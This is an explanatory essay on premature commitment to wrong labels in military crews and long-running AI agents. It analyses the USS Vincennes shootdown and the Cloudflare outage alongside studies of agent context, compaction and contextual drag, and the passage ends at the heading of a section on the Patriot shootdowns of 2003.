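# Early commitment to a wrong classification in crews and long-running AI agents

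## What early commitment is and when holding to a label is a mistake

People who monitor complicated systems often have to decide what something is before they know much about it. A radar operator calls a contact hostile, or an engineer blames an outage on a database. Each judgement is a classification, or label, that later steps rely on. Early commitment means settling on a classification before the evidence warrants it, in a way that hinders revision. To revise a classification is to change it, or one's confidence in it, because of new evidence. Accident investigators have described early commitment in military crews, such as the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes, who mistook an airliner for an F-14 fighter in 1988. Researchers now test for it in AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a long task step by step.

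An everyday case is the outage on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for other firms' websites. When its network began returning errors, its engineers at first suspected an attack. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) gives their reasons. The network kept recovering and failing again, which was unusual for an internal fault. The company's status page, which runs on outside infrastructure, also went down at about the same time, and some of the team came to suspect that an attacker was targeting both. The status page failure was a coincidence. The cause of the network errors was a change to database permissions, which doubled the size of a configuration file and pushed it past a limit in the traffic software. The network kept recovering because every five minutes the database produced either a good or a bad copy of the file.

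Errors began at 11:28, and by 13:37 the team was confident that the file was the cause. Prince does not say how much of that time the team lost to suspecting an attack. The suspicion was reasonable, and the engineers gave it up. It would have become early commitment if they had read each new log as more evidence of an attack and stopped checking recent changes to their own systems.

### Neighbouring terms

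Settling early does no harm if the label is right or stays open to correction. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) therefore use "premature commitment" only for early settling that prevents useful revision. They ran an AI agent ten times on each of 100 questions and compared the model's internal states across runs partway through. When those states were very similar, the runs also tended to behave more alike from then on. But the degree of similarity overlapped between questions the agent nearly always got right and questions on which it mostly repeated one wrong answer, so an observer can learn little from how firmly an agent has settled about whether it should have.

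Anchoring occurs when a first value, item or judgement influences later judgements more than it should. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described it mainly as a habit in numerical estimates, in which people start from an available value and adjust from there. The value need not be relevant. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, suggest testing doctors with an irrelevant anchor such as "you are the 47th patient today".

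Confirmation bias is seeking, reading or weighing evidence in favour of what one already believes. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, stresses that people do this unwittingly, unlike a lawyer who builds a case on purpose, and that they do it even when they have no stake in the answer. Martínez and Martínez distinguish it from anchoring by timing, with anchoring concerning the weight given to the first information and confirmation bias the handling of what follows. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* instead counts a general tendency to undervalue unwelcome new information as anchoring. Both biases preserve the first impression, so a doctor's final diagnosis can't show which one was involved. Martínez and Martínez therefore want experimenters to record what doctors suspected before they received a misleading cue and which tests they ordered after it.

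Premature closure is drawing a conclusion before enough information is available, whether or not contrary evidence arrives later. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tried to observe it directly by measuring reading time. They gave 58 medical students written cases, some of which contained a striking but misleading finding. When that finding came at the start, the students spent 0.44 seconds per word on the case, compared with 0.49 without it, and their average accuracy score fell from 0.27 to 0.11. When it came at the end, accuracy also fell, but reading time did not change detectably. They regard premature closure as a consequence of misplaced confidence rather than a bias in its own right. They concede that faster reading could reflect confirmation bias. They had also told the students to work quickly and that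 first impressions are often correct.

Sunk cost is a different reason for persisting. People stay on a course because of the effort they have already put into it. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, looked for an equivalent in AI agents by filling an agent's history with ten steps of fruitless work. Several models then changed strategy less often than after a neutral history of the same length. Describing the work as someone else's made no detectable difference, so the agents' persistence may have little to do with the reluctance people feel to write off their own effort.

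The remaining kind of mistake is plain error, a wrong answer not caused by an earlier label, and it is common. In a study by Al Essa and colleagues, students scored only 0.27 on cases with no misleading finding, and in 13% of those cases they named the kind of disease that the finding would have suggested. When the finding appeared at the start of the case, they did so 33% of the time. Only the difference of 20 percentage points is an effect of the finding, but without the comparison group an observer would have attributed all 33% to it. A single accident or failed run has no comparison group, so an error that fits an earlier label may not have been caused by it.

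### Updating a label by Bayes' rule

To call a label wrongly held, one needs a standard for how far the evidence should have moved it. Bayes' rule supplies one, and its simplest form uses odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a classification is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if the classification is true divided by its probability if a rival is true. A ratio above 1 favours the classification, a ratio below 1 makes the evidence counter-evidence that favours the rival, and a ratio near 1 barely changes the odds, however well the evidence seems to fit. Nickerson reports that people often look only at how well an observation fits their own hypothesis and don't ask how probable it would be under the alternative. At Cloudflare,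 a flood of errors fitted an attack and a broken file equally well. The failure of the separately hosted status page, however, was more probable under an attack, and it misled the team by bad luck.

In an invented example, an air-defence crew estimates from experience that an unknown contact has a 20% chance of being hostile. The crew then receives a signal that a hostile aircraft is 20 times more likely to produce than a harmless one. Three later readings are each 3 times more likely from a harmless aircraft than from a hostile one, a likelihood ratio of 1/3 for "hostile".

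| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio | Odds of hostile | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| First signal | 20 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| First later reading | 1/3 | 5 to 3 | 63% |
| Second later reading | 1/3 | 5 to 9 | 36% |
| Third later reading | 1/3 | 5 to 27 | 16% |

After one contrary reading, the crew should be less sure but still think "hostile" the more likely classification, so keeping the label is not yet a mistake. The second reading makes "hostile" the less likely classification, and a crew that still believes it is wrong by its own evidence. How long a crew should keep a label depends on how strong the early evidence was. If the first signal had carried a ratio of 200, the odds after all three readings would still be almost 2 to 1 in favour of "hostile", and the crew would be right to keep the label despite several weak pieces of counter-evidence.

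The multiplication is valid only if each reading adds independent information. If all three come from the same faulty instrument, they may provide little more evidence than a single reading, and the correct figure is closer to 63% than to 16%. People who appear to ignore repeated warnings are sometimes justified for this reason.

Now suppose the crew misreads one of the three as its opposite and enters a ratio of 3 instead of 1/3. The odds are then 5 to 3, or about 63%. The misread reading cancels one of the correct ones, leaving the crew where it was after a single contrary reading. The crew reasons correctly from the readings it recorded, so a check of its reasoning alone would not find the error.

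A different fault arises if the first signal came from another object. The ratio of 20 should then be left out of the calculation, and the correct odds are 1 to 4 divided by 27, or 1 to 108, a probability of under 1%. A crew that includes the ratio but handles every later reading perfectly still arrives at 16%. To find the error, the crew has to re-examine the evidence the label was first based on, because more care with new evidence won't correct it.

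### Acting on a label that one still doubts

Whether to act depends on how bad each mistake would be, as well as on how likely the contact is to be hostile. Let F be the harm from acting on "hostile" when the contact is harmless, and M the harm from failing to act when it is hostile. Acting has the lower expected harm when the odds of "hostile" exceed F divided by M. If the act is to raise the alert, and a missed attack would be ten times as bad as a needless alarm, the threshold is odds of 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. At 16%, the crew should stay on alert even though it believes the contact is probably harmless. If the act is to fire, and the crew counts killing a planeload of passengers as ten times as bad as missing an attacker, the threshold is odds of 10 to 1, or about 91%, so the crew should not fire even at the 83% it reached after the first signal.

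So a crew can reasonably treat a contact as hostile while thinking that it is not, and the crew's behaviour alone does not reveal early commitment. This is safe only as long as everyone distinguishes how the crew is treating the contact from what it believes about it. A newcomer who finds the ship at full alert may mistake this precaution for evidence that the contact is hostile.

### Five places where a label can do harm

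A wrong label can spoil an inquiry at several points, and the remedy depends on the point.

Early commitment can narrow what people seek. If the crew never asks for the three later readings, it stays at 83%, even if it reads and calculates everything correctly. Nickerson gives an example from experiments on learning concepts, in which someone who believes the hidden concept is "small red circle" and tests only small red circles never finds out that small blue ones count too. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models between bias in selecting evidence and bias in interpreting it, and argues that selection matters most for systems that explore on their own.

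Crews and agents can also fail to look at evidence they already have. A crew may never call up the second page of a display, and an agent may open only two of the ten documents a search returns. This failure differs from a narrow search because the counter-evidence was already available.

Errors in perception and recording come next. Someone looks at a reading but sees or writes down something else, like the crew that entered 3 for 1/3. Noise, haste and poor displays cause such slips even when no label is involved. To attribute the slips to a label, one has to show that they support it more often than they otherwise would.

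People may also read the evidence correctly but give it too little weight. Suppose the crew needs two contrary readings to change its mind as much as one should. After three readings it is still undecided, with 49% confidence in its label when it should have 16%. Discounting a reading is sometimes right, since instruments do fail. The sign of bias is that people look for faults only in the readings they dislike.

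The last place is the report to others, where "probably hostile, on one signal" easily becomes "hostile". The listener then doesn't know that the label was uncertain or what it was based on, and so cannot withdraw it if the signal turns out to belong to something else. Worse, the crew may hear its own report repeated and mistake it for confirmation. If the crew counts it as a second signal with a ratio of 20, the odds rise from 5:1 to 100:1, or 99%. The three contrary readings then lower the probability only to 79%.

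In AI agents, some of these places are visible in logs. Xiao and Yu gave agents a wrong hypothesis and recorded whether counter-evidence appeared in the search results, whether the agent opened it, and whether the final answer was right. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of runs in which counter-evidence appeared fell by 55.5 percentage points, and accuracy fell by 43.5 points. With Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, counter-evidence appeared as often as before, but accuracy fell by 15.2 points, so the damage came after the search. When an agent opens the right document and still answers wrongly, we can't tell from a log of opened documents whether it misread the document or discounted it.

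### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as one that lists the files in a folder. The program runs the tool, adds the request and the tool's output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model replies with a final message.

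The context is the text the model receives as input at a given step. In the Codex loop, it keeps everything from earlier steps word for word, including the model's own messages and reasoning items. If the model wrote at step 3 that the fault lay in the database, that sentence is still part of its input at step 40.

Each model has a context window, a limit on how many tokens (the word fragments that it processes) one call can hold, so agent programs compact long histories. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. When the context reaches about 90 to 95% of the limit, the program asks the model for a summary of the work so far, discards the old text and continues from the summary. In the paper's tests, compacting earlier and more often hardly changed the task scores of the two models with the largest windows that compacted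 often enough to judge. The agents could reread their own files, but rules that existed only in the context were sometimes lost. In one programming test, about one of three rules against cheating was missing after the first summary, and about two were missing after the tenth.

A summary may also lose the grounds for a label, keeping "database fault" but dropping the log line that made it doubtful. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) argues that prose summaries erase the record of sources an agent would need to revisit its reasoning. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, measured how far summaries mix observation with inference. They checked each entry in 667 summaries by a widely used agent program for a source in the tool outputs or the previous summary. An automatic judge found no source for 3.4% of entries that recorded exact identifiers, such as names and numbers, and for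 67.7% of entries about work still to do. The judge was strict, so these figures are upper limits, and a plan without a source can still be a good plan.

The agent, however, cannot tell the two kinds of entry apart afterwards. In 29 of 35 failed runs that Min and Chen traced back, the action that caused the failure followed a particular summary entry, and in 25 of those 29 the tool outputs either gave the entry no support or contradicted it. In one run the user wanted to send a friend certain films "as per their request". In the summary, this became an instruction to send the list of films, and the agent sent every title it had found.

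### An agent's own words and a crew's shared picture

Earlier text also influences a model when it hasn't been summarized. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code that plotted data with one method, then asked for another method. The model kept a setting from its first answer that was correct there but a bug in the second. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that models become more confident in their choice after seeing answers in the context, even wrong ones.

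A wrong solution can mislead a model even when the model has been warned about it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models incorrect solutions and asked them to check each one and then solve the problem afresh. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20%, and it still fell substantially when the models were told that the solution was wrong. The strongest models had the smallest drops. On one set of competition problems, GPT-5 went from 88.8% to 88.1%, while the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 17.5%.

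*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes after seeing their own past mistakes, but that Qwen3 models with step-by-step thinking switched on did not. Reasoning only partly protected the models in Cheng and colleagues' test, perhaps because that test set hard problems with a wrong solution attached, while the 2025 paper tested whether models could carry out many successive steps accurately. Many of the wrong solutions in Cheng and colleagues' test came from other models, and Xiao and Yu did not find an effect of ownership. Together, these results suggest that the presence of the text affects models regardless of who wrote it.

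An early statement in an agent's context is similar to part of a crew's shared picture, the common understanding that people build from displays, logs and talk. Cloudflare's engineers, for example, used an incident chat to share their worry that the outage might continue a recent series of large attacks. An agent's early statement remains in its context at every later step, and later conclusions build on it. Some agent systems also divide the work between agents. Anthropic describes sub-agents that explore at length and return a summary of one or two thousand tokens, so the lead agent receives a report without the observations behind it.

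A crew has several people, each with a memory and often a screen of their own, and any of them may doubt the label and speak up. In a single agent, the same model makes the observation, writes the conclusion and rereads it later, so there is a second opinion only if the designer adds one. But crews have problems with no clear counterpart in agents, such as fear, fatigue and deference to rank. A sailor's memory of a reading may drift towards the label within minutes, whereas an agent can check the original reading in its context until compaction removes it. After that, the agent can check the reading only if someone saved the raw output to a file, and it may have no reason to open that file.

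## The investigation of the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14. The ship's combat system had recorded its radar measurements and many of its operators' button presses, so investigators could compare the crew's account with a record of the aircraft's flight. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) makes this comparison. It is usually called the Fogarty report, after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. Fogarty served on the staff of Central Command, the headquarters responsible for American forces in the Gulf, so he was not an outsider.

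Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking merchant ships, and the US Navy was escorting tankers. Iraq had mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in 1987, and American captains had since received orders allowing them to fire before an attacker did. In late June 1988 Iran moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by military and civilian aircraft, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

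On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the cruiser's helicopter. The Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery closed on the boats and opened fire at 0643Z (Greenwich time). Closing on the boats took the cruiser into Iranian waters, a fact the Navy at first kept out of the public version of the report, according to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's history office. Flight 655 took off four minutes after the ships opened fire, 27 minutes behind schedule, and headed towards the fight.

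Captain Will Rogers commanded from the combat information centre. An experienced officer sat beside him as air adviser and told him what mattered in the air. An identification supervisor worked out what each contact was, and an information coordinator kept track of contacts and reported them to other ships. An air coordinator was nominally in charge of both. Four large screens displayed each track's position, course and speed, but not its current altitude. To know whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare successive altitude readings on a small console panel.

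### From take-off to intercept

At 0647Z the ship's radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away, at 900 feet. An operator labelled it "unknown – assumed enemy". Standing orders required that label for every track coming out of Iran, so the label reflected only where the aircraft had come from. The aircraft's transponder was replying in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. The identification supervisor checked a timetable of airline flights but did not match the aircraft to Flight 655, which was running late. Cox also blames the missed match on the dark room and a time-zone difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai.

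The first challenge, at 0649Z, went out to an "unidentified Iranian aircraft". A minute later the identification supervisor announced a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with the code 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Several people also believed they heard the ship's signals-intelligence room report an F-14, though the operator there denied it. The information coordinator queried the aircraft again and received only Mode III. In the same minute he reported an F-14 to other ships, the air adviser reported one to the task force commander, and another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen.

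At 0651Z, with the aircraft 28 miles away, the air adviser announced that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned back. The commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, agreed but told the ship to warn it first. One operator was now challenging an "Iranian fighter" on the military distress frequency. In the same minute, another operator told an "unidentified aircraft" on the civilian distress frequency that its identity was not known.

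An officer then noticed that the aircraft was climbing slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and told Rogers and the air adviser "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Nobody else disputed the F-14 label, and Fogarty's timeline shows no check made in response to the remark.

At 0652Z the aircraft was 20 miles away at about 10,000 feet, and an operator addressed it as an "Iranian F-14" in a warning. Rogers held his fire because he still had doubts: the ship had detected none of the radar emissions he would expect from a fighter. In the next minute, however, he heard that the aircraft was descending and accelerating towards the ship. He turned the firing key at 0654:05. According to the ship's own data, the aircraft was then about 12 miles away, above 12,000 feet and still climbing, at about 380 knots. Two missiles hit it at 13,500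 feet, 7 minutes and 8 seconds after it was detected.

### How another aircraft's signal became the airliner's

Fogarty traced the Mode II report to how the identification supervisor had used his equipment. To query an aircraft, he selected, or "hooked", its symbol on his screen, and a separate indicator displayed replies from that location. The area from which it accepted replies, called the read gate, did not follow the aircraft unless the operator moved it. He had hooked the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it hooked for almost 90 seconds, so the gate stayed near the airfield while the airliner flew on. That day a layer of air near the surface was carrying radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have sent the reply that he attributed to the airliner. Fogarty did not establish which aircraft sent it.

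The supervisor drew a sensible conclusion from a reading that belonged to something else. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft equipped for Mode II, so the reply would have been close to conclusive if it had come from the tracked aircraft. Once the gate error is known, the reply should be given no weight, like the misattributed first signal in the invented example of the air-defence crew. The crew had a chance to discover the error, because their combat system automatically queried every nearby track in all the main modes once a minute and never received anything but Mode III from the airliner. But Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III and flew along airline routes, so once the crew had accepted the Mode II reply, a Mode III reply did little to contradict it.

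Much of the other evidence that Rogers cited separated a fighter from an airliner poorly:

- **Silence.** A briefing for ships entering the Gulf had warned that on the military frequency "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft". Silence on the civilian frequency was better evidence, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor it. The warnings were also too vague for a pilot to know which aircraft they were meant for.
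- **Speed.** Airbuses normally climbed at 350 to 370 knots, and Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400. The airliner's 380 knots was within the fighters' range and only 10 knots above the usual one for a climbing Airbus, so it was weak evidence for a fighter.
- **Position.** The aircraft was a little over three miles from the centre of its air corridor, and the crew were used to seeing airliners fly exactly along the middle. But the corridor extended ten miles to each side.
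- **An apparent turn.** The air adviser thought the aircraft veered towards the Montgomery after Rogers ordered operators to illuminate it with fire-control radar. On the tapes, the system did not assign an illuminator to it until after Rogers had turned the firing key, so any turn was not a reaction to the beam.

The fear of a suicide attack made the problem worse. Standing orders warned that such an attacker would probably behave normally until the last moment. If a crew takes that possibility seriously, ordinary airliner behaviour is about as likely from an attacker as from an airliner, so hardly anything the aircraft does can be evidence that it is harmless.

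### A climb that the crew remembered as a descent

The crew's memories of altitude matched the tapes fairly well at first, then diverged. The table gives some of the recollections in the U.S. Department of Defense report.

| Distance or moment | Who recalled it | Altitude recalled | Altitude on the tapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | Air tracker | 12,000 feet | 8,400 feet |
| 20 miles | Civilian-frequency operator | 10,500 feet | about 10,000 feet |
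| 15 miles | Information coordinator | 11,000 feet | about 11,000 feet |
| 15 miles | Air controller | 7,700 feet | 11,000 feet |
| During the engagement | Identification supervisor | 7,800 feet, at 445 knots | above 12,000 feet, at 380 knots |
| 10 miles | Air tracker | 7,800 feet | 12,950 feet |

Several people cited an altitude of 7,800 feet in their testimony, but for different moments. Fogarty suggested that the air controller had remembered a real reading but placed it too early. The airliner passed through about that altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell towards the sea.

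The crew may also have learned the number from one another. On the day of the shootdown, the ship sent a message reporting a descending aircraft at 7,800 feet and 445 knots. Investigators began interviewing on 6 July, and formal hearings began a week later. By then, a crew member who had never noticed the altitude could have heard it from colleagues, so the five matching accounts can't be treated as independent measurements.

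These memories matter because the descent reports are known only from testimony. The ship recorded its radio circuits, but the internal voice circuits that carried the reports are not on Fogarty's list of recorded circuits. His analysts also could not recover what Rogers, the air adviser, and the tactical action officer (who directed the fight with the gunboats) did at their displays. We know what altitude data the ship held, but not exactly who said what about it before the ship fired.

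### How one operator's reports reached the captain

Net 15, an internal voice circuit, was meant for the captain and a small group of coordinators. On 3 July so many others had joined that the signal degraded, and the crew had to switch between it and net 16. The information coordinator worried that the gunboats were distracting the officers from the aircraft, so he gave updates at every pause he could find, and towards the end he was reportedly shouting.

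The air adviser accepted the reports of a descent and passed them to Rogers as fact. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, criticised the adviser for this in a review attached to the report, because a glance at the console in front of him would have shown the altitude increasing. The adviser explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with these operators before and found them reliable. Rogers, who was watching the gunboats and dealing with a jammed gun, relied on his adviser in the same way.

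The air coordinator might have provided a second check, but Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside his own and left the post to someone who had qualified only through on-the-job training. On the tapes, this officer repeatedly pressed the wrong button in the firing sequence, and he selected the missile only after Rogers had turned the key. Fogarty concluded that the information coordinator saw the air coordinator as inexperienced and weak, and so began acting as a leader himself. Everyone accepted the information coordinator's reports, and Fogarty thought they "could have influenced" the decision to fire.

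Three other crew members supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his own review that it was unclear whether they had reached that conclusion independently. If they had heard it on the communications net, their agreement added no evidence, however convincing it sounded to the officers.

### Scenario fulfillment

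Fogarty could not explain from the tapes why operators had reported a descent. He asked for help from the Navy's medical corps, which sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist. They arrived after the hearings had closed on 19 July. Fogarty signed his report on 28 July and acknowledged in it that its psychological opinions "draw heavily" on theirs.

According to those opinions, stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". The information coordinator and the identification supervisor became convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 after the brief Mode II report. From then on, the coordinator "appears to have distorted data flow in an unconscious attempt" to fit the evidence to a scenario he already had in mind. The report calls this "scenario fulfillment". It offers this as a possible explanation of one man's reports, not of the original IFF error,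 for which Fogarty had a mechanical explanation.

Some evidence supports the medical team's account. The coordinator had a strong prior belief, and the mistaken reports supported it. He was also under severe pressure, as the ship was firing its guns and turning hard at 30 knots, which threw books and equipment across the room. Crist considered the team's account the most reasonable one available.

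The timing of the wrong reports is harder to explain. From about 0650Z the coordinator believed the aircraft was an F-14, yet Fogarty found that the ranges and altitudes passed to Rogers were correct until it was about 15 miles away, at roughly 0653:45. If the label distorted the coordinator's perception, it did so only in the last half-minute. Other operators also used the wrong label while reading the data correctly. They addressed one challenge to an "Iranian fighter" at 7,000 feet and gave its altitude as 9,000 feet in the next. Both altitudes matched the ship's data, so believing the aircraft was an F-14 did not generally prevent people from seeing that it was climbing.

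This was a single accident, so there is also no comparison group of tired operators who read altitudes without having already classified the aircraft. Fogarty recommended further study of stress in such crews, and the Navy later funded a research programme on decisions under stress.

### Range mistaken for altitude

Fogarty suggested simpler explanations. He wrote that, in the excitement, the coordinator might have called out only the range, which listeners mistook for altitude, or might have misread his panel and swapped range and altitude.

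Details elsewhere in the report support this idea more strongly than Fogarty's brief mention of it suggests. According to Crist, the coordinator reported that the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet per mile. An operator who mistook range in miles for altitude in thousands of feet would see that rate of descent, because an approaching aircraft's range falls by one mile for every mile it flies. The coordinator also recalled no change in altitude between 15 and 11 miles, and a report every mile after that. He placed the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. The altitude he remembered, 11,000 feet, would have matched the range reading at 11 miles, and the two would then have fallen together.

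This explains the coordinator's own reports without assuming that his beliefs altered what he saw. It does not account for the speed of 445 knots, or for some crew members' recollection that the descent began at 20 miles or more. The label may still have contributed, since people may be slower to question a swapped number if it agrees with what they expect.

### Track number 4474

A third explanation is that someone correctly read the data of another aircraft. Dotterway (1992) states it most fully in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis that draws on interviews with Rogers.

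American and allied ships shared their contacts over a data link that gave each contact a four-digit track number. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, reported the same aircraft as 4131. The Vincennes's system matched the two tracks, adopted 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting the operators. By Rogers's account, the destroyer USS Spruance had meanwhile given the number 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. When the British warship HMS Manchester joined the link, the A-6 appeared in the Vincennes's system under the airliner's old number.

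Rogers told Dotterway that when the airliner was 20 miles away he asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in the number and answered that the contact was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots. Everyone assumed this was the aircraft approaching the ship.

The tapes confirm part of this story. The Manchester did transmit a friendly A-6, more than 100 miles away, as track 4474. At 0652Z, the minute in which the airliner reached 20 miles, one operator on the Vincennes called up that track for five seconds. The A-6 was flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 and 450 knots, much closer to the A-6's speed than to the airliner's 380.

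Fogarty had ruled out a "link crossover" because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 at the same time. The later explanation concerns the number 4474, which passed from one aircraft to another, so his finding does not refute it.

The tapes contain only that one look-up, which is a greater difficulty because a single altitude reading cannot show a descent. The system dropped the track 40 seconds later, before the point when Fogarty says the altitude reports to Rogers became wrong. Someone may have looked up 4474 at one of the displays whose use analysts could not recover, but there is no record of it. Rogers's question does not appear in Fogarty's timeline either, and Rogers had an obvious interest in blaming the numbering system.

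Dotterway's statistics are weaker evidence than they seem. She collected 18 altitudes that crew members had recalled and found a moderate downward trend over time, with a correlation of −0.49 (−1 would be a perfect straight line down). She then removed nine of them, seven because they were close to the altitudes on the tapes, and the correlation among the rest strengthened to −0.84. Removing altitudes consistent with a climb was bound to make the rest look more like a descent. The result would be much the same if the people who recalled the other nine had misremembered the airliner's altitude.

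Cox nevertheless presents the mix-up as established fact. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that the number was reused, one operator saw the wrong aircraft's data, and this may have started or reinforced the talk of a descent. If so, more than one error could have occurred, with the A-6's data suggesting a descent at 20 miles and swapped numbers seeming to confirm it later.

The explanations call for different remedies. Training people to question their assumptions might help against scenario fulfillment, but it would do little for an operator who cannot tell that a track number has changed. Fogarty recommended an option to display altitude on the large screens and a way to make the read gate follow the hooked aircraft. Crowe wanted the screens to show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

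### Whether the ship would have fired anyway

Crowe argued that the F-14 label had made little difference. Without it, he reasoned, the contact would have remained an unidentified aircraft that the crew assumed to be hostile. It had come from a military airfield, was heading straight for a ship already in combat, and did not answer. The captain would have had to treat it the same way, and there was no time to learn more. Crowe also thought it unlikely that the descent reports, which began only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, had determined it.

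The other two senior officers did not fully agree. Crist wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty believed that Rogers had acted prudently given what he was told, but that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data.

Crowe is right that the decision did not depend on the label alone, because Rogers also had to weigh the harm each mistake would do. But the label influenced the approval he received. Admiral Less took into account that the Vincennes had identified the aircraft as an F-14 and that it was inbound, and he had no independent data to check either claim. The rules of engagement also required positive identification before a ship fired, unless the aircraft had committed a hostile act or shown hostile intent.

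On other days, the "assumed enemy" label had not been enough to cause a shootdown. Under the standing order, crews first gave that label to every airliner leaving Bandar Abbas, including Flight 655, which flew twice a week. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft, only two of them commercial, although more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the area each week. Crews evidently recognised most airliners without challenging them. The explanation must therefore include the F-14 report, the battle, or both. This does not prove Crowe wrong, since the earlier flights had not approached a ship during a gun battle.

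The review process also affected what the public could learn about responsibility. Crist had censured one officer, whose name the Navy blacked out. One released copy of the U.S. Department of Defense report includes a paragraph in which Crowe recommends withdrawing the censure, partly because a private letter of correction could not stay private after so much publicity. Another copy omits that paragraph.

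### The view from USS Sides

The crew of USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, tracked the same aircraft and heard the Vincennes crew call it an F-14. Their captain, Commander David Carlson, judged that it was not a threat. He noted that it would not pass close to his ship, it emitted no military radar signals, earlier flights had behaved similarly, and an F-14 had limited ability to attack ships. He saw it at 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane.

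Before that, an officer on Sides had ordered a fire-control radar lock on the aircraft. Airliners normally carry no equipment to detect this, whereas a fighter's crew would probably notice and react. Cox reports that the aircraft did not react, which suggested it was an airliner, and that Carlson believed it was one.

Carlson's judgement shows that an officer could hear the F-14 report and still give weight to the evidence against it, but not what he would have done in Rogers's place. The aircraft was crossing his field of view, while from the Vincennes it stayed on the same bearing and kept getting closer, as an attacker would. Unlike the Vincennes, his ship was not exchanging fire with gunboats. The Fogarty report also records his conclusion as "non-threat", a judgement about danger to the Sides that could also have fitted an F-14 on its way to attack the Vincennes.

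Two sailors on Sides identified the contact as a "Haj" flight, the crews' name for the regular airliner from Bandar Abbas. One said they had both reported this to the officer directing the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. By 0653Z people in the ship's information centre were shouting about a commercial aircraft. According to Cox, Carlson assumed that the cruiser's more advanced radar gave Rogers a better picture, and did not pass on his own assessment.

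## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and later air-defence misidentifications

In the first two weeks of the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen, after the batteries' computers had reported incoming missiles. The first classification came from a machine, whereas the crew of the Vincennes had labelled Flight 655 an F-14 themselves. That difference raises the question of whether the Patriot crews read later data to fit the label, as scenario fulfillment would imply, or accepted it because they had little time or means to test it.

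### How a Patriot battery labels a track

MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes how a Patriot battery's launchers, radar and control station work together. The radar tracks objects in the air, and computers calculate each object's altitude, speed and path. The software uses these to classify the object as a friendly aircraft, a hostile aircraft or a particular type of missile. The crew sees the result as an icon on a screen.

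The software also uses identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft should reply automatically with the right code. A missile never replies, so the software treats silence as one sign of a missile.

The next step depends on the operating mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), which draws on Hawley's more than 35 years of work on the system as an Army psychologist, describes a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the air is more crowded and objects are harder to tell apart. Hawley calls Patriot's software "brittle" in these conditions, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous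 situations unreliably. Automatic mode also gave operators few opportunities to influence the system.

### The loss of Tornado ZG710

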